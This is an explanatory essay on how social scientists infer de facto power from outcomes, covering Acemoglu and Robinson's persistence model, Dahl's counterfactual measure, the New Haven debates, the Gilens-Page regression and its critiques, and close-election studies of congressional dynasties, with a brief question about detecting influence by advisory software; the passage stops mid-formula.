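# Detecting de facto power: how researchers infer who governs from outcomes, and whether the methods work for AI systems

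## De jure and de facto power, and what it takes to tell them apart

De jure power is power that formal rules assign, as when a constitution lets a parliament tax or a job description lets a caseworker approve a claim. De facto power is the ability to get the outcomes one wants whatever the formal rules say, for instance through wealth, organisation, force or control of information. The two usually largely overlap. When they differ, researchers can't tell who governs from the rules alone and have to infer it from outcomes. Political scientists and economists have built methods for this since the 1950s, mostly to study landowners, political families, armed groups and rulers. The same problem now arises with software and chatbots that advise officials, because an official can keep every formal power and still sign whatever the software recommends.

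Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) gives an invented example. Whenever the president of the XYZ Corporation announces a new policy, the top officials comply at once. An investigator then finds that the head of the sales department had proposed each of those policies to the president beforehand. The official titles are accurate, but they don't show who runs the company. To find that out, Dahl looks for a record of who took which position and when.

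### Why a reform can leave power where it was

In *De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson define de jure power as power allocated by political institutions, such as constitutions or electoral systems. De facto power comes from collective action (members of a group contributing to a shared cause even though each would rather leave the work to others), brute force, or channels such as lobbying and bribery. In their account, policy depends on the sum of the two.

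Acemoglu and Robinson wanted to explain why economic arrangements can survive political reform. In *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (2006), they count eight constitutions in nineteenth-century Colombia, nine in Peru and eleven in Bolivia, yet the terms on which farm labourers worked changed little in much of Latin America after colonial rule ended. Their other regular example is the US South, where a low-wage plantation economy outlived slavery. They published the full version of the theory in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008).

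A society has a small elite, say landowners, and a large number of citizens who work for wages. Labour markets can be competitive, or the elite can hold wages down by force or law. In each period the two groups compete for control. The group with more total power sets the labour rules for that period and chooses between democracy and nondemocracy for the next.

Each landowner has far more at stake than each worker. Suppose 1,000 workers could each produce 1 unit, and there are 10 landowners. If repression wastes a tenth of output and leaves workers half of the rest, each worker earns 0.45 instead of 1, a loss of 0.55. The landowners share the other 450 units, so each gains 45. Because a unit of money is worth the same to both, a landowner will keep spending on influence well past the point where a worker would stop. In the model's equilibrium, if there are enough citizens, only the elite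 spends anything on influence.

Citizens still have power from two sources. Sometimes they manage to organise, in a strike or an uprising, and nobody can predict when. Democracy also gives them a fixed advantage, through votes. In symbols, with $Z$ for the elite's total spending and $\phi$ for how much power each unit buys:

$$P^{E} = \phi Z, \qquad P^{C} = \omega + \eta \ \text{(in democracy)}, \qquad P^{C} = \omega \ \text{(otherwise)}.$$

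Here $\omega$ is the citizens' unpredictable strength, and $\eta$ is the advantage democracy gives them, the de jure part of their power. The elite picks its spending before anyone knows $\omega$, and it wins control if $P^{E}$ is at least $P^{C}$.

Suppose five families make up the elite, and each unit they spend buys one unit of power. Before democracy, they spend 40 units in total. The citizens' power is at or below 40 in 70% of periods, so the families control the labour rules 70% of the time. A reform then brings democracy, which gives the citizens 10 more units of power.

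| | Elite spending | Citizens' gain from democracy | Elite wins if citizens' own strength is at most | Odds of elite control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 40 | 0 | 40 | 70% |
| After it, spending unchanged | 40 | 10 | 30 | about 60% |
| After it, once the elite responds | 50 | 10 | 40 | 70% |

Before the reform, the families stop spending at 50 because another unit would bring each of them no more than the 1 it costs. If control is worth about 111 to each family, and one more unit at a threshold of 40 raises their chance of keeping control by 0.9 percentage points, that unit brings in 0.009 × 111, or about 1. Democracy lowers the threshold to 30. Citizens' strength is more likely to be near 30 than near 40, so one more unit now adds 1.2 points, worth about 1.33. The families therefore spend more until the threshold is back at 40, which takes 10 more units, or 2 per family.

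The general result has the same form. If $f$ is the probability density of the citizens' strength and $G$ is what control is worth to one member of the elite (this period's extra income, plus the value of starting the next period without democracy), the elite's best spending satisfies

$$\phi f(\phi Z_N)\,G = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi f(\phi Z_D - \eta)\,G = 1,$$

with $N$ for nondemocracy and $D$ for democracy. Both can hold only if $\phi Z_D - \eta = \phi Z_N$, which means $Z_D = Z_N + \eta/\phi$. Spending rises by just enough to cancel the reform. Acemoglu and Robinson call this invariance: the odds of each set of economic rules are the same in democracy and in nondemocracy. It is a claim about odds. Repressive rules still come and go from one period to the next, and a historian who looked at a single decade after the reform could see the citizens win and conclude that everything had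 changed.

An observer who tracks only outcomes sees 70% before and 70% after and learns nothing about the struggle in between, which shows up in the extra 10 units spent on lobbying, patronage or paramilitary wages. That extra spending is pure waste, because the landowners pay more for the same result and workers end up no better off, leaving aside any public services that democracy provides.

### Partial offsets and captured democracy

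Exact invariance is fragile, as its originators acknowledge. It holds only if money buys as much influence in a democracy as outside one, the cost of influence rises linearly, and democracy's advantage simply adds to the citizens' strength. If free courts or a watchful press make bribery less effective under democracy, the elite recovers only part of what it lost, and its odds of control stay lower than before. The more robust prediction is that de facto power will shift to offset part of a reform's effect, and how large a part is an empirical question.

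One counterintuitive prediction is that, within limits, giving citizens a larger advantage in democracy makes elite control more likely, because democracy becomes worse for the elite and they have more reason to end it. If the advantage is large enough, though, there is an equilibrium in which the elite stops spending to regain control and democracy becomes permanent. Even then, depending on expectations, the older pattern of contest and recovery may remain possible under the same constitution.

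In the basic model, whoever wins control decides both the labour rules and the regime. Acemoglu and Robinson then suppose that overthrowing a democracy takes more power than bending its policies. Suppose the landowning families in the earlier example again spend 50, and a coup needs a margin of 15 over the citizens. If the citizens' strength turns out to be 25 or less, the families can end democracy. If it is between 25 and 40, elections continue but the families write the labour law. This is captured democracy, which keeps the form of democracy while its policies favour an elite. Under somewhat stronger assumptions about $f$, repressive labour rules are more likely in such a democracy than under nondemocracy, because the elite there spends both to get its policies and for the chance of ending democracy. Citizens still prefer democracy if it brings them enough other benefits, such as public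 services.

The 2006 and 2008 articles offer a theory with historical illustrations and no estimates. The model assumes that the same people form the elite in every period and under every regime, so elite persistence (the same people, families or groups keeping control after the rules have changed) can't count as one of its findings. In parts of Africa and Latin America, however, new rulers replaced the old after independence and then governed just as badly, a pattern Acemoglu and Robinson connect with the sociologist Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy". Acemoglu (2019) concedes in his lecture slides, *Persistence and Dysfunctional Democracies*, that the theory does not account for the persistence of bad rulers in Congo or Ethiopia, or for the re-creation of inequality in Bolivia. A researcher who follows family names will miss these cases, and one who follows only policies will mistake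 them for the survival of an old elite.

### When the rules change, and when they don't

The theory deals mainly with situations in which the rules change but the same people keep power, and most empirical studies look at these situations too. A dictator falls, or a country introduces term limits or elected councils, and the researcher asks whether the people who ran things before still do. Reforms are convenient to study because they have a date and usually a place, so researchers can compare the same place before and after, and often compare it with a neighboring place that did not reform.

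The worry about AI is the opposite, that power will shift while the rules stay the same. The law still requires the judge to decide or the minister to sign, and they still do, but their decisions increasingly depend on a recommendation, summary or score that someone or something else produced. If that happened across enough of a society, it would amount to what some writers call gradual disempowerment. The model allows for such a shift. If $\phi$ rises, each unit of spending buys more influence, and the elite's odds of control rise with no change to the constitution. Better technology for persuasion or surveillance would raise $\phi$.

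This is much harder for a researcher. No law marks the shift in power, so it may have no date, and the formal record looks identical before and after. A null result is also harder to interpret. If policy stays the same after a democratic reform, that needs explaining. When an office adopts software without changing its rules, unchanged decisions could mean that the software has no influence, or that officials now rely on it completely and it happens to recommend what they used to decide by themselves.

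### Why an outcome that suits someone proves little

Suppose, says Dahl, that a man stands on a street corner and commands all drivers to keep to the right-hand side of the road. They all do. No one would credit him with power over traffic. A policeman who turns cars off a road on which they would normally go straight ahead does have it. The difference is in the counterfactual, what would have happened if the person, group or system under study had been absent or had wanted something else. Dahl measures power as a difference between two probabilities:

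$$M = p_1 - p_2,$$

where $p_1$ is the probability of the outcome if the actor acts and $p_2$ the probability if the actor does nothing. If the Senate raises taxes with probability 0.4 after a televised appeal by the president, and with probability 0.1 without one, then the appeal has a power of 0.3.

Dahl had only people and their institutions in mind, but he notes that the measure does not depend on what the actor intends. That is useful if the actor is a computer program and nobody can say whether it wants anything. Power also has to be measured separately for each kind of decision, because an actor can have a lot of it over one and little over another. When Dahl, James March and a colleague ranked 34 US senators by their apparent influence on votes between 1946 and 1954, Senator Byrd was in the high group on taxes and the low group on foreign policy.

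In practice, researchers seldom observe $p_2$. They observe that an outcome happened and that somebody liked it. This can happen in four ordinary ways even if that person had no power over the outcome.

People can get what they want without having power if others already want the same thing. In Dahl's example, the drivers he commands to keep right wanted to do so anyway. The philosopher Brian Barry, whose argument *power and luck* (2012) sets out, calls the probability of getting what you want without trying "luck", and the amount that trying adds to it "decisiveness". Someone who gets the law they want 90% of the time looks powerful, but if it would have passed 85% of the time regardless, trying added only 5 percentage points. A trade association whose members happen to want what most voters want will usually get its way, but it may have no influence.

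**Anticipated reactions.** People adjust to what they expect others to do, which can make someone without influence look powerful and can hide the power of someone who never has to act. Dahl ranked senators by their recorded votes, because almost no record exists of what senators did before each vote. He recognized that a "chameleon" who takes no position, guesses where the majority will land and votes with it would come out at the top of the ranking, although the influence runs entirely from the Senate to him. Conversely, a legislature may drop a bill because its members expect a veto, so the president gets the desired outcome without acting. The president may have real power here, or the members may have guessed wrong about what the president would have done. Either way there is no act to measure, and the legislature responds before the president does anything, which violates Dahl's simple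 rule that an exercise of power must precede its effect.

Two things can occur together because they have a common cause, even if neither influences the other. Districts with rich soil may have both wealthy landowning families and governments that spend heavily on irrigation, because good soil makes landowners rich and irrigation profitable. The families need not have asked for the spending. A judge and a risk-scoring program may agree on most defendants because both rely on the same criminal record, in which case they would agree as often if the judge never saw the score.

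People without influence can still get their way often by chance. If 100 such people each have a preference on ten yes-or-no decisions, and each decision is equally likely to go either way, on average between five and six of them will get their way on at least eight. Anyone who identifies the powerful by listing the people who usually win will include these five or six, and with a little effort will find a plausible explanation for each one's success.

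### Research designs that supply the missing comparison

Each of these problems comes from not knowing what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can't observe that, so they look for a case similar enough to the one under study that they can use the comparison to estimate the missing probability. The numbers below are invented.

**Regression discontinuity** compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, which are alike except for what the cutoff decides. Suppose a law says that towns of 10,000 people or more elect their mayor, while the governor appoints the mayor of any smaller town. A town of 9,900 and one of 10,100 should have much the same soil, rich families and politics. If roads that serve large estates get 41% of the road budget just below the line and 40% just above it, then electing the mayor made almost no difference to who benefits, as we would expect if an elite had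 bought back its influence. The comparison holds only near the line, so researchers can learn little from it about a city of half a million, and it breaks down if towns can inflate their population figures to get across.

**Difference-in-differences** compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one. For example, two welfare offices apply the same rules, and one gives its caseworkers a program that recommends approval or refusal. Over the next year, its approval rate falls from 70% to 58%. The other office's rate falls from 68% to 64%, perhaps because the economy improved and fewer people qualified. Subtracting the second office's 4-point fall from the first's 12-point fall gives an estimate that the program lowered approvals by 8 points. This assumes that the two rates would have changed by the same amount without the program, which might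 not hold if a factory closed near one office. The estimate also doesn't identify whose power caused the fall. It may reflect the wishes of the manager who set the program's thresholds or of the company that sold it.

An **instrumental variable** is a source of near-random variation in a cause, which researchers use to isolate its effect. For example, comparing firms that own radio stations with firms that don't can't show whether ownership helps a firm win public contracts, because rich firms own more stations and win more contracts anyway. But suppose the government allots broadcasting licences by lottery, and 80% of winners end up with a station, compared with 20% of losers, who buy one from somebody else. Winners get a contract 32% of the time and losers 20% of the time. Winning the lottery therefore raises ownership by 60 percentage points and contracts by 12, so owning a station raises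 the chance of a contract by 12/60, or 20 percentage points, for the firms whose ownership the lottery decided. The calculation fails if winning the lottery helps in some other way, for instance by giving firms access to the minister.

**Event studies** measure what changes in a short window around a sudden event. Suppose a minister's closest adviser dies in a car crash, and over the next two days shares in a construction firm the adviser had always favoured fall by 6% while the stock market falls by 1%. The 5-point gap is the value investors placed on the adviser's goodwill towards the firm. No rule has changed and the minister is still in office, so this design can detect power that has no formal basis. The event must be a surprise, because if the adviser had been ill for months, the shares would have fallen long before the death and the two-day window would have shown almost nothing. Share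 prices also reflect only what investors believe about power, which is some evidence of who holds it but can be wrong.

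## Whose wishes become policy: New Haven in the 1950s and the United States from 1981 to 2002

The debate over how to detect de facto power began among sociologists and political scientists who studied American cities, which were small enough for one researcher to interview most of the influential people.

### Asking who has power, and recording who wins

For *Community Power Structure* (1953), the sociologist Floyd Hunter identified Atlanta's leaders by asking people who they were. He collected lists of more than 175 prominent residents, and a panel of 14 local judges narrowed them to the 40 most influential. He interviewed 27 of the 40 and asked whom they would want behind a major city project. They largely named each other. Most of them ran companies or banks, and in Hunter's account elected officials mainly carried out what this group had already decided.

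This is the reputational method. It can detect unrecorded influence, but it measures what informants believe. If everyone in town says a certain banker runs things, the banker will top the list whether or not it is true. Informants asked to name ten leaders will also tend to name ten in a city that nobody runs.

In *Who Governs?* (1961), his study of New Haven, Connecticut, Dahl looked for evidence of what people had done in urban redevelopment, the public schools and party nominations for office. He reconstructed the main decisions in each area from interviews and documents, noting who made a proposal, who opposed it and who prevailed. He credited a person with a success for getting a proposal adopted or stopping someone else's.

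The people who succeeded in one area were mostly absent from the other two. The main exception was the mayor, Richard Lee. The city's leading executives and property owners, whom Dahl called Economic Notables, sat on redevelopment committees but seldom started or blocked anything, and they hardly took part in school affairs. None of the fifty prominent citizens Dahl interviewed hinted at a hidden group in control. The sociologist G. William Domhoff, a critic of Dahl, describes the power this decisional method found as "multi-based, issue-specific, and shifting", a view political scientists call pluralism.

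### Issues that never come up

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in "Two Faces of Power" (1962) that Dahl could find power only over questions that somebody had raised. They describe a professor who resolves to attack a policy at the next faculty meeting and then says nothing, perhaps for fear of looking disloyal. The minutes show no dispute, and a researcher who reads them will conclude that nobody exercised power. Bachrach and Baratz called this a non-decision, in which an issue never comes up because someone powerful keeps it off the agenda. They also pointed out that, by Dahl's account, many Notables lived in the suburbs and cared little about the city's schools or nominations, so their absence from those areas is weak evidence of what would have happened had they cared.

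Defenders of Dahl, among them Nelson Polsby and Raymond Wolfinger, replied that nobody can observe a non-decision. Any city council fails to consider thousands of possible measures each year. To claim that someone suppressed one of them while the rest interested no one, a researcher needs a reason from outside the record, and that reason may be only the researcher's own view of what the city should have discussed. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, added that the term covers two situations. In one, somebody covertly kills an issue, and a researcher can look for the phone call or the threat. In the other, prevailing values and procedures keep the issue from arising, and there may be no act to look for. Researchers face the same difficulty when software selects which cases an official sees.

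In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), John Gaventa looked for power that a record of open disputes would miss. He studied a coal valley on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee, where a company based in London owned most of the land and paid little property tax on it. Residents seldom complained in public, so a record of open disputes would barely have mentioned the company. Gaventa reasoned that if residents were content, they would stay quiet even when the company's hold weakened. In the early 1970s, with community organisers at work in the region, residents formed their own groups and challenged the company over its taxes and its use of the land.

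That is good evidence that at least some of the earlier silence was not consent, because people voiced their grievances once doing so became less risky. But the organisers may have brought some of the grievances with them, and one valley cannot show how common this kind of silence is.

Domhoff re-examined the New Haven case using Dahl's original interviews, which Dahl shared with him, and records from the Chamber of Commerce and other archives. Dahl had credited the redevelopment programme to Mayor Lee, but in *Who Really Rules?* (1978) Domhoff argued that business leaders and Yale University had been working on it before Lee took office. If so, Dahl used the right kind of evidence but started the record too late, and Lee resembled the president in Dahl's own XYZ Corporation, who announces policies that the head of sales has already proposed. Anyone who traces decisions has to choose a starting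 point, and the effects of earlier influence will look like someone else's initiative.

### A regression on 1,779 policy questions

Decision records cover a few issues in one place, whereas *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, covers 1,779 issues. These came from national survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy. Gilens and a team of assistants searched news reports, government data and congressional publications to find out whether each change had happened within four years of the survey.

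Gilens used each survey to estimate how support for a policy varied with income, then took the estimated support at the 50th and 90th income percentiles. The 50th percentile, a household income of about $51,000 in 2012, represents the average citizen. The 90th, about $146,000, represents the economic elite.

For interest groups, Gilens took the organisations on *Fortune* magazine's lists of the most powerful lobbies, added ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying, and coded where each stood on each proposal. A group that was only somewhat for or against counted as half. The score is

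$$I = \ln(\text{groups in favour} + 1) - \ln(\text{groups against} + 1).$$

With five groups in favour and one against, the index is ln 6 − ln 2, or about 1.1. Because of the logarithm, each additional group on the same side adds less than the one before.

Gilens and Page then estimated

$$Y = a + b_1 C + b_2 E + b_3 I + e,$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the government adopted the change and 0 if it did not. $C$ and $E$ measure support among median-income and affluent citizens, in log-odds, and $e$ is whatever the model leaves unexplained. Each predictor runs from 0 to 1, so a coefficient gives the change in the predicted chance of adoption between its lowest and highest values. The standard errors are 0.08 or 0.09.

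| Whose preferences | Coefficient when entered alone | Coefficient with all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Median-income citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The wishes of ordinary citizens seem to affect policy a great deal when the model includes no one else's. That effect almost disappears once the model also includes the affluent and interest groups. If those two are neutral, a proposal has roughly a 30% chance of being adopted whether few or many ordinary citizens want it. Its chance rises from 18% to 45% as support among the affluent goes from one in five to four in five. Gilens and Page conclude that ordinary citizens often get what they want, but only because the affluent tend to want it too, which in the previous section's terms is luck without decisiveness.

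Interest groups don't make up for this, because their positions are almost uncorrelated with what the average citizen wants (0.04). When Gilens and Page analyzed business groups and mass-membership groups, such as unions, separately, business groups had a coefficient of 0.43 and mass-membership groups 0.24. The average group of each kind had about the same influence, so the gap comes mainly from the fact that about twice as many business groups take a side on a typical issue.

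The model explains only 7% of the variation in outcomes. Gilens and Page attribute this partly to crude measures, but influences they did not include could also account for much of the unexplained variation.

The survey questions partly address Bachrach and Baratz's objection. They include proposals that Congress never seriously discussed, so proposals that politicians refused to consider still count as failures. Gilens and Page acknowledge that they cannot distinguish these from proposals that politicians considered and rejected. Issues that no pollster asked about are missing from the data.

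### What the near-zero coefficient depends on

Across the 1,779 questions, support among median-income and affluent respondents has a correlation of 0.94. A regression can separate the two only through the small differences between them, and survey error can easily be as large as those differences. Some of the error is shared, because a slanted question pushes both groups' answers the same way. Without a correction, the regression gives estimates that Gilens and Page call implausible.

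They therefore compared 116 sets of similar questions from the same year, attributed 17% of the covariance between the two groups' preferences to shared error, and removed that share. This lowered the correlation to 0.78, and the 0.03 comes from the corrected data. Peter Enns (2026) re-analysed the same questions in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* and found that the result is highly sensitive to the correction, which he considers almost certainly too large. Nobody can know the true amount of shared error, so he draws no firm conclusion from the regression either way.

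Omar Bashir's *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) also challenged the coefficient, using simulated data in which ordinary citizens had substantial influence. The true coefficient was about 0.4, but Bashir reported that the method put it near zero in more than 20% of trials. Gilens reran the code and found that Bashir had generated about 50,000 data sets and kept only the 2,500 or so that resembled the real data in certain respects. Bashir had also turned a continuous outcome into a yes-or-no one in a way that shrank the coefficients. Without these two steps, the method put the coefficient near zero less than 1% of the time. Gilens's argument is stronger, because a high correlation between predictors widens the standard errors but doesn't by itself push a coefficient towards zero. His reply doesn't resolve the problem of shared survey error, though.

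It also matters who counts as affluent. Enns notes that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could together have reached the 90th percentile of income in 2022, at just over $155,000. Gilens and Page answer that people at that level think more like the rich than the average citizen does. On 13 questions in a 2011 survey, the views of the top 2% of earners had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the top 10%, and of 0.69 with those of the average respondent. But that survey included only 76 people from the top 2%. The data don't separately measure what millionaires wanted, and a finding about the 90th percentile can't show whether millionaires govern.

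### Counting the disagreements

If two groups want the same thing, the outcome can't show which of them the government listened to. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?* (2017), therefore set aside the 1,594 questions on which majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed, leaving 185.

| | Adopted | Not adopted | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle in favour, affluent against (78) | 20 | 58 | 26% |
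| Affluent in favour, middle against (107) | 40 | 67 | 37% |

When middle-income and affluent Americans disagreed, the middle won 87 times (20 adoptions and 67 blocked proposals) and the affluent won 98 times. The middle therefore won 47% of the time, and Bashir gets the same figure. This contradicts Gilens and Page's statement that a majority of citizens who disagree with the economic elite "generally lose".

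If the government had ignored both groups, though, the middle would have won more than half of these disputes, because most proposals fail and the middle was more often the side that wanted no change. The government adopted 60 of the 185 proposals, or 32%. If every proposal had had that chance, regardless of who wanted it, the middle would have won about 98 disputes and the affluent about 87. The actual result was the reverse, so by this estimate the affluent won about 11 more disputes over 22 years than expected.

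Even that small surplus is uncertain. The difference between adoption rates of 26% and 37% is at the edge of statistical significance. Bashir also found at least nine questions in the data about the North American Free Trade Agreement, each counted as a separate victory for the wealthy although there was only one agreement. If most of them are among the 185, they could account for much of the surplus.

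Of the proposals that the affluent got passed over the middle's objections, Branham and colleagues coded 15 as conservative and 8 as liberal, including approval of the abortion pill RU-486. The middle never got a conservative measure passed over the objections of the affluent.

The regression and the count can both be right because they use different information. The regression uses the degree of support on all 1,779 questions, while the count includes only those on which the two groups disagreed. Branham and colleagues found that when both groups were on the same side, a proposal was about 10 points more likely to pass if the affluent favored it more than the middle did.

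Gilens has a more basic objection to the counts. In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, a reply to an earlier critique by Enns, he distinguishes influencing policy from merely agreeing with it. A group could win 47% of its disputes with the affluent because business lobbies or the president happened to take its side. That is a fair point, and it applies equally to the 53% of disputes that the affluent won. In a joint reply of May 2016, excerpted by Election Law Blog, Gilens and Page maintained that none of the criticisms undermined their central claims.

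### The 2026 re-analysis

Enns mainly criticizes a different test, from Gilens's earlier work. To find out whose side the government takes, Gilens had looked only at questions on which two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. On the 723 questions where the 10th and 90th income percentiles differed by that much, support among the affluent predicted whether a policy was adopted (a coefficient of 0.46) and support among the poor did not (0.02).

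Enns shows that selecting the questions in this way can hide the influence of the poor. Suppose the affluent like two proposals more than the poor do. Support among the poor for these proposals is 20% and 40%, and their chances of adoption are 40% and 50%. The poor like two other proposals more than the affluent do. Support among the poor for these is 60% and 80%, and their chances of adoption are 35% and 45%. Within each pair, 20 more points of support from the poor add 10 points to the chance of adoption. But a single line fitted through all four proposals is flat, so the government appears to ignore the poor. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group disappears when the groups are pooled.

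The real data have this structure. When Enns allowed proposals that the affluent liked more to have a different baseline chance of adoption, the coefficients became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. He also simulated a world in which both groups had equal influence, and Gilens's test gave −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, close to the published result.

Enns also shows that these data cannot establish that the poor have as much influence as the affluent. He simulated a world in which only the affluent mattered and applied a corrected test, which balances the two kinds of proposal. The poor scored 0.31 and the affluent 0.32. The two groups' wishes are so alike in these data that even the corrected test cannot separate one group's influence from the other's.

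A defender of Gilens can also point out that, in the corrected model, a proposal with a given level of support among the affluent has about twice the odds of adoption if the poor like it less than the affluent do. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"?* (2026), put this to Enns and asked whether the political conclusion had changed much. Enns answered that the pattern is hard to read as influence, because politicians would have to track the gap between the two groups' opinions and ignore the opinions themselves. In 1986, for instance, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor favoured a $700 million cut in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. By this pattern the cut had a better chance because the affluent disliked it slightly less than the poor did, even though the affluent opposed it by about five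 to one. Enns suspects that organised interests, the very rich or politicians themselves favour the proposals that the affluent like more than the poor do.

Enns then dropped the income groups and asked whether policy follows the public as a whole. It does, with a coefficient of 3.11, against 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups. The difference between the public and business is not statistically significant. These coefficients come from a logistic model, so they aren't comparable with Gilens and Page's. The result is decent evidence that policy doesn't ignore public opinion, but it can't show whose opinion counts, because the public's views have a correlation of 0.95 with both those of the poor and those of the affluent. More survey questions of the same kind would not fix that. Enns recommends other evidence, such as field experiments on legislators and records that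 link campaign donations to what legislators then do.

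## Close elections and political families in the US Congress

Close elections allow a cleaner comparison than surveys of public opinion because a few hundred votes can decide which of two evenly matched candidates holds office. Researchers can then follow what happens to each candidate. Economists have used such races to study whether holding office creates power that lasts after the person leaves. Members of the US Congress can't legally leave their seats to relatives, so if time in office makes it easier for their relatives to win office, the family has gained de facto power.

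*Political Dynasties* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Snyder, 2009) combined biographical data on everyone who served in Congress between 1789 and 1996 with an official directory that records members' family ties. About 8.7% of members had a relative who had entered Congress before them. The Breckinridge family supplied 17 members between 1789 and 1978. Legislators elected in the 1990s were about 354 times as likely to have a father who was a legislator as they would be if occupations did not run in families. The ratio is 24 for doctors and 37 for economists.

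### Inherited talent or inherited power

Political dynasties, families with several members who have held elected office, would exist even if office conferred no lasting advantage. A family may have money or a gift for public speaking that would have put both mother and son in Congress. Dal Bó and colleagues separate the two explanations with a small model. Let $k$ be a person's political capital, meaning anything that helps in getting power, from talent to a familiar name, and let $y$ be the power the person gets. The successor's capital is

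$$k^{s} = \delta k + \gamma y.$$

Here $\delta$ is the share of capital that passes down whether or not the parent held office, and $\gamma$ is what the parent's power adds to the child's capital. Holding office creates lasting power only if $\gamma$ is above zero.

Researchers can't estimate $\gamma$ by comparing families. If each unit of capital brings $\beta$ units of power, then, leaving aside luck in the parent's own career, each extra unit of the parent's power is associated with $\delta + \beta\gamma$ more power for the successor. A measured value of 0.5 could reflect pure inheritance of talent ($\delta = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0$) or a mixture ($\delta = 0.3$, $\beta\gamma = 0.2$). Either explanation could also account for the gap in the raw data, where 9.5% of members who served more than one term had a relative enter Congress later, compared with 6.9% of those who served only one.

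### The comparison at a margin of zero

To isolate $\gamma$, researchers need some people to have held power for longer than others for reasons unrelated to their families. Dal Bó and colleagues looked at members of the House of Representatives who were running for re-election for the first time. Let $X$ be the member's margin of victory, negative for a loss, which researchers call the running variable. Let $Y$ be 1 if a relative later enters Congress and 0 if not. The regression-discontinuity estimate is the jump in the average of $Y$ where the margin crosses zero:

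$$\tau = \lim_{x \downarrow 0} E[Y \mid X = x] \;-\; \lim_{x \uparrow 0} E[Y \mid X = x].$$

Each member has two possible outcomes, $Y(1)$ after a win and $Y(0)$ after a loss, and only one of them happens. The continuity assumption is that the averages $E[Y(1) \mid X = x]$ and $E[Y(0) \mid X = x]$ both change smoothly as $x$ passes zero. If it holds, $\tau$ equals $E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = 0]$, the average effect of winning for members in a tied race. The assumption is reasonable if chance, such as the weather on polling day, affects every candidate's vote and nobody can control the exact total. It fails if well-connected candidates can secure the few extra votes they need to win a close race.

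Suppose the chance of having a later relative in Congress rises steadily from 2% for members who lose by 10 points to 4% for those who barely lose, and from 8% for those who barely win to 11% for those who win by 10 points. If races are spread evenly over this range, losers average 3% and winners 9.5%, a gap of 6.5 points. Part of that gap exists because stronger candidates tend to come from stronger families. The effect of winning is only the 4-point jump between members who barely lose and those who barely win.

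Some losers run again and get back into Congress, so the jump understates the effect of a longer career. If a quarter of narrow losers return, winning raises the share of long careers by only 75 percentage points, and the effect of a long career is the 4-point jump divided by 0.75, or about 5.3 percentage points. This is the instrumental-variable calculation, with the result of the first re-election race as the instrument for time in office.

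### What Dal Bó and colleagues found

In races with a margin under 2.5 points, 8.2% of the 267 winners later had a relative enter Congress, compared with 3.6% of the 253 losers. That is about 22 people against 9. Dal Bó and colleagues left out members who had a relative in Congress before them and members born too late for their relatives to have had time to follow them. They also left out members who died in office, because a relative often steps into the vacancy.

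Serving more than one term raises the chance that a member's relative later enters Congress by an estimated 6.2 percentage points. This instrumental-variable estimate uses all races within 25 points and fits a curve on the vote margin. Its standard error is 2.7 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 point to more than 11. The chance was 5.8% among members with short careers, so a longer career roughly doubles it. A 2007 version of the paper put the increase at about 70%. Dal Bó and colleagues get the same 6.2 points when they use only races within 2.5 points, and 3.6 when they use races within 5 points, so the result doesn't depend on the fitted curve. The effect is 14.9 points in the South and 4.0 in the rest of the country.

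Statistical significance alone would not be enough to trust such a result. *No, I don't believe that claim based on regression discontinuity analysis that* (2020), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, rejects a published finding that winning a close election adds five to ten years to a US governor's life. The jump at the cutoff was statistically significant, but the post objects partly on grounds of common sense. The result on families is less surprising, since a few more years in office plausibly bring a better-known name and more friends in the party. But so few politicians near the cutoff had relatives who later entered Congress that a handful of cases could change the estimate substantially.

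That makes the second instrument important, because it draws on different variation. For a member running for re-election, it is the share of other House members from the same state and party who won re-election that year. A bad year for the party ends careers for reasons that have little to do with any one member's family. Dal Bó and colleagues estimate an effect of 5.5 points this way, though it is significant only at the 10% level. Because a father and son may both have benefited from the same favourable climate, the researchers also excluded relatives who entered within ten years, and estimated an effect of 6.4 points.

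That leaves a problem if one party dominated a state for generations, because its members would be re-elected together and their children would have the same easy path to office much later. The controls for state and party remove what is constant about each state and about each party nationally, but not a party's long hold on a particular state. The second instrument is therefore supporting evidence, weaker than the close races.

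Dal Bó and colleagues don't establish how the advantage passes down. Legislators from political families were 6 percentage points less likely than others to have held public office before, which doesn't fit the idea that growing up around politics draws children to public service. They were also more likely to represent the state they were born in, where a family's name and contacts help most. They were rarer in states where the two parties were evenly matched, perhaps because a party that is sure of winning can nominate its leaders' relatives without risking the seat.

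### The Philippines, Britain and Norway

The effect looks much larger in the Philippines. Querubin (2016), in *Family and Politics*, reports that candidates who barely won their first election were around five times as likely to have a relative in office later as candidates who barely lost and never served, up from four times in an earlier version. Part of the difference from the American result may come from the comparison group, which excludes candidates who lost once and later won. Those may be the losers with the strongest families. Dal Bó and colleagues kept such candidates in and rescaled the estimate instead. Querubin thinks that office helps relatives mainly through access to public resources, if they first run while the incumbent is still in office. This argument is relevant to what happens when term limits force incumbents out.

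Van Coppenolle (2017), in *Political Dynasties in the UK House of Commons*, applied the American design to Britain and found nothing. The setting seems ideal for dynasties. In the 1830s nearly half of all members of Parliament (MPs) either had a relative who sat before them or would have one who sat after them. Many constituencies elected more than one MP, so a candidate could lose the first seat and still win the second. Van Coppenolle therefore defined the margin around the last seat,

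$$m = \frac{v_i - v_j}{V},$$

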